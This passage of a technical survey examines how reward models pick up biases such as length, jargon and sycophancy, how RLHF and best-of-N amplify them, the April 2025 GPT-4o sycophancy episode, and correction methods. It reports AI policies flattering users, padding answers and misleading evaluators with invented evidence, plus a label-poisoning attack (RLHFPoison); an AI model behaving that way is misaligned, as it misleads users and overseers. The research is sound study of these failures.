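Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response was structured, it was labelled as the better one 65.5% of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

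The labels explain some of the biases better than others. They favour structure most clearly, but people share that preference. Jargon is the best candidate for a learned bias, since the labels slightly favour it and the judges clearly disliked it. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the training labels were related to the feature in about the same way as the judges' choices. The judges mostly picked the shorter version, so the labels hardly explain why the reward models picked the longer one.

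Fine-tuning the models on up to a thousand new pairs in which the exaggerated response lost made them choose jargon and vagueness much less often. This shows that new labels can reduce these preferences, but not that the original labels caused them.

A bigger problem with reading the study as evidence about annotators is that most of the training labels appear to have come from other models. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human, but *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the 81,973 labels in the original collection. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied 59,539 and GPT-4 supplied 8,504, together 83%. A further 6,709 follow a rule that prefers refusals for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones. People rated how helpful the responses were in the remaining 7,221 pairs, or 9%. The four reward models used a revised version of the collection,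 whose mix may differ somewhat.

So the study is good evidence that these reward models judge jargon and vagueness differently from humans, and suggestive evidence that the training data contributed to the difference. It provides very little evidence about mistakes by human annotators.

### Biases in five later reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three were second-generation Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model built on DeBERTa.

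To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, where padding can't change whether an answer is right. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded correct one of about 480 words. A reward model unaffected by length would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases, and none of the five did. The DeBERTa model often chose the padded correct answer, although it did no better than chance when the two answers had similar lengths. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a wrong answer over a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

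On the other four biases, the results were as follows.

- **Overconfidence:** All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- **Sycophancy:** On questions that a model otherwise got right, it sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
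- **Model style:** Rewards were weakly related to how much a response resembled the writing of a particular language model. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.
- **Answer order:** The position of the correct option in a list affected whether the reward model chose it, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

The overconfidence result matches what Hosking and colleagues found in crowdworkers, who missed most of the errors in authoritative answers. But Fein and colleagues examined the trained models and not the labels used to train them, so the cause of most of these biases is still unknown. The reversal of the length bias is the most informative result because it suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the data, but the old and new models also differ in many other ways.

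### Planting a bias in the labels

The strongest causal evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a bias themselves. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair that contained the format under test. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in that format and the formatted one won. They tested each trained reward model on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

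| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses the list | Chooses the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

About a hundred pairs were enough to give the model a clear preference for lists, and about five hundred gave it a very strong preference for bold text. Since the added pairs were the only change, they must have caused the difference.

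The design makes the effect as large as possible. No other pairs contained the format, so nothing in the data contradicted the planted pairs, and the model could learn only about format from them. When real annotators prefer lists, that preference competes with differences in quality, and some other annotator will have rejected a bad list. The table therefore shows how little biased data can be enough to bias a reward model, but not how much bias ordinary labels cause.

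Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, came closer to real annotator error by reversing existing labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a separate dataset, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. For each training pair, they then estimated how the trained model's loss on a small trusted set would change if that pair had slightly more weight in training. To look for length bias, they used a trusted set in which concise, helpful responses were labelled as preferred.

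A flipped pair ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Reversing the labels on the most harmful pairs and retraining raised accuracy on the trusted sets. This supports a causal link from labels to model, though the labels to reverse were chosen by their effect on those same sets.

They also ran the method on the original, unflipped human labels and had people check the 100 pairs that seemed to most harm the model's judgement of concise answers.

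| Pairs checked | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to connecting real human errors with a real model's bias. The labels that pushed hardest against concise answers were wrong more than three times as often as random ones. But the influence scores only approximate the effect of retraining without a pair, and the hundred most extreme pairs are weak evidence about the thousands of others. The 38 correct labels also pushed the model towards length, and in those pairs the longer answer really was better.

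Other researchers have planted cruder biases. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training responses, for example 40%. The ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model generally had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared, especially when the share was high. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same phrase in 1,727 semi-synthetic examples. A fixed phrase is far easier to detect than real agreement, so these tests probably exaggerate how quickly a reward model would learn sycophancy from annotators.

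*RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack that plants errors in preference labels. The attacker finds pairs in which the losing response is longer, keeps those where a clean reward model gives both responses similar scores, and flips the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length. An honest annotator with a weak preference for length would mislabel much the same pairs.

### Biases inherited from the base model

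A reward model may keep preferences from the language model it started as. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tests this by training reward models from different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still favoured different values, and the researchers traced these differences to the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to words. This is strong evidence that the base model matters, but it concerns values expressed in word choice, and biases towards length or sycophancy might behave differently.

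Two of the studies above contain hints about those other features. After Zhang and colleagues removed every training pair with bold text, their reward model chose bold text 57.5% of the time. With 200 test pairs, that is barely distinguishable from an even split. Fein and colleagues tested three second-generation Skywork models that shared a training procedure but started from different base models. These sided with a mistaken user 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The model with the highest figure is much smaller than the others, so its size rather than its pretraining could explain the result.

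None of this rules out the labels as a cause. If they shift a preference that the base model already had, both the labels and the base model are causes. To separate their contributions, researchers would need to train each of several base models on each of several versions of the labels and compare the results.

### Labels from AI judges

An AI judge can make directional errors of its own. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs that differed only in format, it chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with lists 75.75%. In existing preference datasets, both people and GPT-4 favoured long responses, bold text and lists, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links, so a reward model that scores emojis highly probably didn't learn to do so from human labels. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment,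 three commercial language models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Written instructions don't reliably prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences from Gemma, which judged responses by Claude's constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive.

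Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly. They had Claude write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony included avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that either emphasized or suppressed each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge emphasized the value and 36.9% when it suppressed it, and was higher with emphasis for all 20 values. Only the judge's criteria changed, so the criteria caused the difference, but the researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect. Twenty values picked at random gave differences in both directions.

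### How the pairs were sampled

The choice of responses to compare can strengthen a bias without adding any labelling errors. In the Magpie datasets, which supply 73% of the original Skywork collection, each pair consists of the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest out of five. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with length, and both follow a normal distribution. That judge's preferred response would be longer in 56% of randomly chosen pairs, but in 63% of pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scored responses out of five.

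Sampling may also explain the imbalance in structure. ArmoRM chose the list in only 50.5% of Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, so lists alone don't seem to raise its scores. The structured responses in the Skywork data may have had better content more often. A reward model could still learn to reward the structure, for the reasons in the previous section. None of these studies tested the effect of sampling directly, which would require keeping the judge fixed, sampling the pairs in different ways and training a reward model on each set.

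### When people really do prefer the feature

Finally, the reward model may be right about what people prefer. People chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did, and annotators sometimes want longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods for weakening the link between reward and length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour longer responses. Those methods therefore removed at least some preference that annotators did have.

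A comparison with human judges can settle this only if the judges are more careful than the original annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowdworkers had three or four minutes per task and no instructions to check facts. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the experiment can't show how many would still have chosen it after checking whether the user was right.

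## How policy training pushes favoured features beyond what annotators saw

A biased reward does limited damage when it only ranks a fixed set of responses. The length bonus described earlier, for example, changed the order of about 9% of pairs. Policy training does more damage because it changes which responses the model writes. It makes high-scoring responses more likely, regardless of why they scored highly, and it can continue until the typical response is longer than almost anything the annotators compared.

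### How training reweights the starting model

The policy maximizes its average reward minus $1/t$ times its divergence from the starting model. If it can take any distribution over responses, the best one is

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)},$$

where $Z_t(x)$, the average of $e^{t\,r}$ under the starting model, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective becomes

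$$\frac{1}{t}\log Z_t(x) - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$.

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{t \times \text{reward gap}}$. In the earlier example, the response that was one unit worse but four units longer had a reward 0.2 points higher. Training multiplies its odds against the better response by 2.7 at $t = 5$ and by 55 at $t = 20$.

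Shapira and colleagues use β for the optimization pressure, here called $t$, but most DPO papers use it for the penalty, which is $1/t$. A larger β therefore means stronger optimization in Shapira and colleagues' notation and weaker optimization in most DPO papers. Liu and colleagues avoid the conflict by writing the penalty as τ.

### Predicting which behaviours increase

Let $g(x,y)$ measure any behaviour, such as the length of a response or whether it agrees with the user. Its average under the trained policy is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{t\,r}$, divided by $Z_t$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ gives Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues:

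$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{t\,r}\right)}{Z_t(x)}.$$

A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with $e^{t\,r}$ across the starting model's responses. This holds whether the reward favours the behaviour itself or something that usually comes with it.

When $t$ is small, $e^{t\,r}$ is close to $1 + t\,r$, so the change is roughly $t$ times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. If this covariance is positive on average over the prompts, every sufficiently small amount of pressure increases the behaviour (Theorem 2). Reducing the pressure therefore slows the drift but does not prevent it.

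For agreement with a false belief, the covariance is the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses, multiplied by the share of agreeing responses and the share of correcting ones. Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.3 points above every correction. A model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time will agree 53% of the time at $t = 5$ and 83% at $t = 10$. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident in its own answer. This holds under weak pressure, but a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time still reaches 17% at $t = 10$.

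Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the averages. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Corrections average only 0.15, so weak pressure favours agreement. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, the rate rises to 60% at $t = 0.75$. It returns to 50% near $t = 1.4$ and falls to 5% at $t = 3$, as the model shifts towards the few corrections that score 3. The reverse can happen if the reward favours corrections on average but gives its highest scores to a few persuasive falsehoods.

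Best-of-N has a similar effect without any training. A response wins if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower. Let $U$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than this one. Ignoring ties, selection multiplies the response's probability by $N\,U^{N-1}$. Theorem 3 is the resulting formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right).$$

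Best-of-$N$ sampling with $N = 16$ makes a response at the 99th percentile of reward about 14 times as likely, and a median response about 2,000 times less likely. If agreeing responses are 20% of the total but half of those with the highest rewards, the agreement rate approaches 50% as $N$ grows.

### A policy that improves and then gets worse

Suppose the starting model's responses vary in quality and in length, with length measured relative to what suits readers best. The two are independent and normal with mean zero, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for quality and 2 for length. The learned reward is quality plus 0.3 times length, as in the earlier example of an annotator bonus. The true value of a response is its quality minus 0.05 times the square of its length, because answers that are much too long or too short serve readers worse.

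Reweighting a normal distribution by $e^{t\,a\,x}$ moves its mean by $t\,a$ times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. Mean quality therefore rises by $0.25t$ and mean length by $0.3 \times 4 \times t = 1.2t$. The learned reward rises by $0.61t$, while the average true value changes by

$$0.25\,t - 0.05\,(1.2\,t)^2 = 0.25\,t - 0.072\,t^2.$$

| Pressure $t$ | Mean quality | Mean length | Rise in learned reward | Change in true value |
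|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.61 | +0.18 |
| 1.7 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 1.04 | +0.22 |
| 3.5 | 0.88 | 4.2 | 2.14 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6.0 | 3.05 | −0.55 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 12.0 | 6.10 | −4.70 |

True value peaks near $t = 1.7$ and returns to its starting level near $t = 3.5$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* defines overoptimization as the stage where raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true one, which here begins at the peak. The learned reward rises at the same rate throughout, so it can't be used to detect this stage. Quality also keeps improving, but the loss from length grows with the square of the pressure and eventually exceeds the gain from quality.

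If extra length were harmless, true value would rise by $0.25t$ indefinitely. 59% of the policy's reward gain would come from length, but the policy would never become worse than the starting model. Halving the bonus to 0.15 points per unit moves the peak from $t = 1.7$ to $t = 6.9$ and makes the best achievable improvement four times as large.

### Beyond the range of the comparisons

At $t = 5$, the average response in this example is 6 units long, three standard deviations above the starting average. Only about one in 740 of the starting model's responses was that long. If annotators compared responses from the starting model, they saw hardly any as long as those the policy now writes. The reward model scores these longer responses by extending the slope it learned from shorter ones.

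Policy training can push a feature too far even if the annotators made no mistakes. Suppose extra length is worth 0.3 points per unit up to 4 units, because the added text contains useful detail, and anything beyond that is padding. Careful annotators comparing ordinary responses would teach the reward model the correct slope for those responses, and the policy would then keep adding length past 4 units. A decline in true value therefore doesn't by itself show that the labels were wrong.

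Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a decline with labels that were correct by definition. Collecting enough human labels for their measurements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of annotators. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the response it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized policies against those models. The policies' gold scores rose at first and then fell, while their scores from the smaller models continued to rise.

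With $d$ as the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-N followed

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\,d),$$

where α and β are fitted constants, and β is neither the pressure nor the penalty. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The constructed example has the same form, with $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.24$. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets.

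In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more comparisons reduced the decline because they brought the smaller models closer to the gold model, which was the standard of success. This is consistent with the claim that more data doesn't remove directional error. If the gold model itself had overvalued length, the same curves would have shown only how highly it scored the responses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out this second gap, between what labellers choose and what they intend.

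DPO and related methods, which train without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of a gold score.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) showed in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO can amplify small differences in length. In the HH-RLHF data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Models trained with DPO on this data wrote answers about twice as long on average, many of them well outside the range of lengths in the data. Weaker penalties produced longer answers.

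A rough calculation shows that a gap of 3.9 tokens is enough to explain this. Suppose length is the reward's only feature, its weight is small, and the two lengths in a pair are independent and normal. The earlier formula for fitted weights then gives length a weight equal to the gap divided by the variance of length. Reweighting multiplies that weight by $t$ and by the same variance, so the variance cancels and mean length rises by

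$$t \times \text{(average length of winners} - \text{average length of losers)}.$$

Park and colleagues used penalties of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which correspond to $t = 2$, 10 and 20. For HH-RLHF, the formula predicts increases of about 8, 39 and 78 tokens, the last of which would double the original length. These are only rough estimates of scale, because real lengths are far from normally distributed and the model learns more than length. Still, they show why a difference that looks negligible in a table of averages may no longer be negligible after training.

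### How much of the gain comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a policy's improvement came from writing longer responses. They trained models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack's labels come from votes on technical answers, and RLCD's labels are synthetic.

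Researchers first grouped responses by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. Language models acting as annotators compared the responses after training with those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
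| Tokens after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with labels from paid annotators, length accounted for all but 2% of the reward gain. That 2% is imprecise because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger penalty, more of them did, and the share not due to length was 15%.

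The simulated annotators may favour length, but that doesn't fully explain the length-only result. When Singhal and colleagues chose the longest of eight responses from the starting model on WebGPT, those responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model pushed the policy towards more descriptive text instead of repetition. The policy trained on the learned reward used 230 tokens and won 58% of the time, which suggests that most of its extra length was unnecessary.

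### Testing the prediction for agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

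They then applied best-of-N to a different language model from the one that had written the responses used to measure the reward gap. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The gap was therefore not just a quirk of one model's writing.

The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but the second model still agreed with users more often overall after PPO than before. This can happen because the total effect depends on the size of the gap on each prompt (the reward for agreement minus the reward for correction) and on how undecided the starting model is. If the gap is +1 on 35% of prompts and −0.3 on the rest, its average is positive. However, one trained model is little evidence about PPO in general.

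The 30–40% figure is less secure than the direction of the drift. The researchers used different instructions to obtain the two sets of responses, so the reward models may have favoured an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and a listed template in which the user suggests the correct answer. The experiment takes the reward models as given, so it tests what optimization does with a preference for agreement, not whether annotator errors created that preference.

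### Approval without correctness

When a policy exploits a reward model, people might immediately reject its responses. It is more worrying if people approve of them, which could happen because the reward model learned its weaknesses from people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge it. In the other, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

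| | Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programs, reward from two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions whether the answers came from the untrained or the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain their extra mistakes. The trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.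 The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

These results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches policies to mislead evaluators, though they may still illustrate what a policy can do when its reward is badly flawed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. The evaluators' task was also unusually hard. Even before the policy was trained, they were wrong on about 40% of two-way questions, where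 guessing would give 50%. The programming experiment also used a fixed rule designed to imitate evaluators, rather than a reward model trained on labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case in a deployed product, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

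OpenAI's update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

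The covariance formula shows how this could happen without any change in users' tastes. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with a user's false belief 0.5 points below correcting it, and user feedback scores it 0.8 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the combined reward favours correction by 0.24 points. Changing the weights to 60% and 40% makes the reward favour agreement by 0.02 points, so training then pushes the model towards agreement. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

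Before release, most automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because users had responded well. If users tend to reward agreement, a trial that measures their approval will favour sycophancy, as the training did.

This is good evidence that approval can rise while the behaviour developers want gets worse, but much weaker evidence about labelling errors. A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two, and nobody knows how many of these users would have changed their rating after careful thought. Some may have enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the feedback signal, so the contribution of user ratings is unknown.

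### When the penalty for leaving the starting model helps

In the worked example, the penalty for moving away from the starting model can prevent the harm. Any pressure below 3.5 leaves the policy better than the starting model, and a pressure of 1.7 gives the best result. But finding that point requires a measure of true value, because the learned reward keeps rising past it, as would the approval of annotators who share the length bonus.

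The penalty also limits good changes along with bad ones. In the example, the policy gains 1.2 units of length for each 0.25 units of quality at every pressure, so a stronger penalty reduces both gains by the same proportion. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the penalty acted like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

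When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average response fell from 230 tokens to 120 on WebGPT but only from 257 to 250 on Stack, and it rose from 94 to 97 on RLCD. Simulated annotators, which may favour length, preferred the resulting policies to those trained under the ordinary penalty in 43–45% of comparisons.

Distance from the starting model is also a poor measure of how much longer responses have become. Park and colleagues added a separate length penalty, and some of their policies then moved much further from the starting model without writing longer answers than policies that had stayed close. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that policies held closer to the starting model relied more on simple features such as length. A tight limit on distance can therefore keep total drift small but increase the share that goes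 toward the wrong feature.

### When fresh labels help and when they repeat the error

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses and fit the reward model again. This directly addresses extrapolation. If the first annotators never saw a response 6 units too long, the new ones will, and they may notice that it rambles. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with fresh labels before each, the final gold score rises by

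$$\beta\,d\,\log k.$$

Using four rounds instead of one would add about $1.4\,\beta d$. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the new labels come from the gold model, so it covers only errors that accurate labels can correct.

If the annotators still add 0.3 points per unit of length and overlook its drawbacks, the new reward is the same as the old one. Repeating the process can then lower the policy's true value if developers measure the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original model, because the pressure from each round adds up. Three rounds at $t = 1.7$ have the same effect as one at $t = 5.1$. The policy's true value peaks after the first round, but after the third it is 0.6 points below where it started.

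Annotators may also notice that very long responses are worse but still add the bonus. They would then choose according to $q - 0.05\,\ell^2 + 0.3\,\ell$, where $q$ is quality and $\ell$ is length. The last two terms are highest at 3 units, so fresh labels would stop the drift there. Responses would still be 3 units too long, which would make each one 0.45 points worse.

Fresh labels therefore help most with faults that become obvious when a policy exaggerates them, as padding often does. They help less with hidden bugs or well-argued falsehoods, and training may make such errors harder to spot if it favours the ones annotators miss. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators adapting to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Their survey presents this as a hypothesis, but it follows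 easily if the same kind of annotator labels every round under the same conditions.

The new comparisons may also contain little information about the favoured feature. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response can show directly whether annotators prefer agreement. If a policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, 32% of randomly sampled pairs are of this kind. Once it agrees 98% of the time, only 4% are, so even careful annotators would have few chances to correct the bias unless developers deliberately included responses that disagree.

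## Methods that reduce the bias and the extra information they need

A developer can't tell annotators' errors from their preferences using noisy labels alone, so any method that removes a length bonus needs more information. The developer can get it by paying experts to judge a small sample, naming a feature that shouldn't affect the reward, writing comparisons whose right answers are already known, or changing the labelling task so that annotators make fewer mistakes.

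### A small set of trusted labels

If a dataset has 95,000 cheap labels with a length bonus of 0.3 points per unit and 5,000 careful labels without one, training on all of them only reduces the bonus to about 0.29, because 95% of the labels are cheap. Training on the careful labels alone removes the bonus but discards all the other information in the cheap labels.

*ABC-Align* combines the two kinds of label. At each training step it computes three gradients, each of which is the direction in which a set of labels pushes the model. The first, $g$, comes from the careful labels. The second, $g'$, comes from cheap labels on the same pairs, and the third, $G'$, from cheap labels on a larger set. The combined gradient is

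$$g' + a\,(g - g') + b\,(G' - g').$$

The difference $g - g'$ measures the cheap labels' error on the pairs for which the developer has both kinds of label. If both sets are random samples of the same pairs, $G' - g'$ averages zero, so it affects only the noise. On average, a fraction $1-a$ of the cheap labels' bias remains.

Setting $a = 1$ would remove all the bias, but a few careful labels make a noisy correction. With plenty of cheap labels, the best compromise is

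$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias in the gradient, $n$ is the number of careful labels per step, and $S$ is the noise in each careful label that the cheap ones can't help to cancel. If $B^2$ is four times $S/n$, then $a$ is 0.8 and a length bonus of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.06. With ten times as many careful labels per step, it shrinks to less than 0.01. Since nobody knows $B$ or $S$ in advance, the method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training.

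One experiment treated 5% of the Skywork labels as trusted and had other reward models label the remaining pairs. The table shows how often the trained reward models predicted held-out Skywork labels.

| Agreement of the cheap labels with Skywork's | Trusted labels only | Pooled labels | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained labeller) | 66% | 55% | 71% |

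The last row is puzzling because an untrained labeller's labels provide no useful information and shouldn't raise accuracy from 66% to 71%. Some of the gain probably has another cause, such as a difference in how training proceeds.

The cheap labels were wrong mainly on pairs that differed in verbosity and formatting, so the experiment tests directional error. But the paper reports only accuracy, not whether the trained models still favoured long answers. The trusted labels were ordinary Skywork labels, most of which came from other models. The experiment therefore shows that a small sample can bring a reward model's judgements closer to a chosen standard. The reward model will still favour long answers if the experts who set that standard do.

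### Subtracting a named feature

If a developer decides that length shouldn't affect the reward, they can remove its effect without collecting new labels. Some reward models have two outputs, or heads. In training, one learns to follow length and the other learns to be unrelated to it, and the developer discards the length head before training the policy. Post-hoc calibration instead takes a finished reward model, estimates the average reward at each length, and subtracts it.

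*Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested a published calibration method on five reward models. Across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before calibration. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer responses after calibration.

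Suppose, for example, that average reward rises by 0.5 points per unit of average answer length across questions, but by only 0.1 per unit of length among answers to the same question. If length varies as much between questions as within them, the overall slope is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 points per unit of length brings the overall slope to zero but leaves a slope of −0.2 within every question. Because a policy answers one question at a time, the corrected reward would push it toward shorter answers more strongly than the original pushed it toward longer ones.

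*BA-DPO* makes its correction during training, with a separate bonus $\theta_k$ for each annotator $k$. The loss on a comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(u + \theta_k\,\Delta),$$

where $u$ is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen response has the named feature, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. When an annotator with a positive bonus picks the longer response, the bonus accounts for part of the choice and the policy learns less from it. A choice of the shorter response teaches the policy more. The developer discards the bonuses after training.

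A developer can estimate from the labels how much more one annotator favours length than another, but not how much they all favour it. Raising every bonus by 0.2 and lowering the reward for length by 0.2 leaves the predicted choices unchanged, which is the same problem as in Worlds A and B. BA-DPO resolves it by initialising every bonus at zero and the policy at the starting model. In the paper's experiments, the bonuses then captured most of the shared preference. A developer can also set a target, such as having the feature in half of all responses.

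In one test, the researchers added signatures to responses and gave simulated annotators a preference for women's names. The starting model used women's names half the time. A small model used them 96% of the time after DPO and about 55% of the time after BA-DPO.

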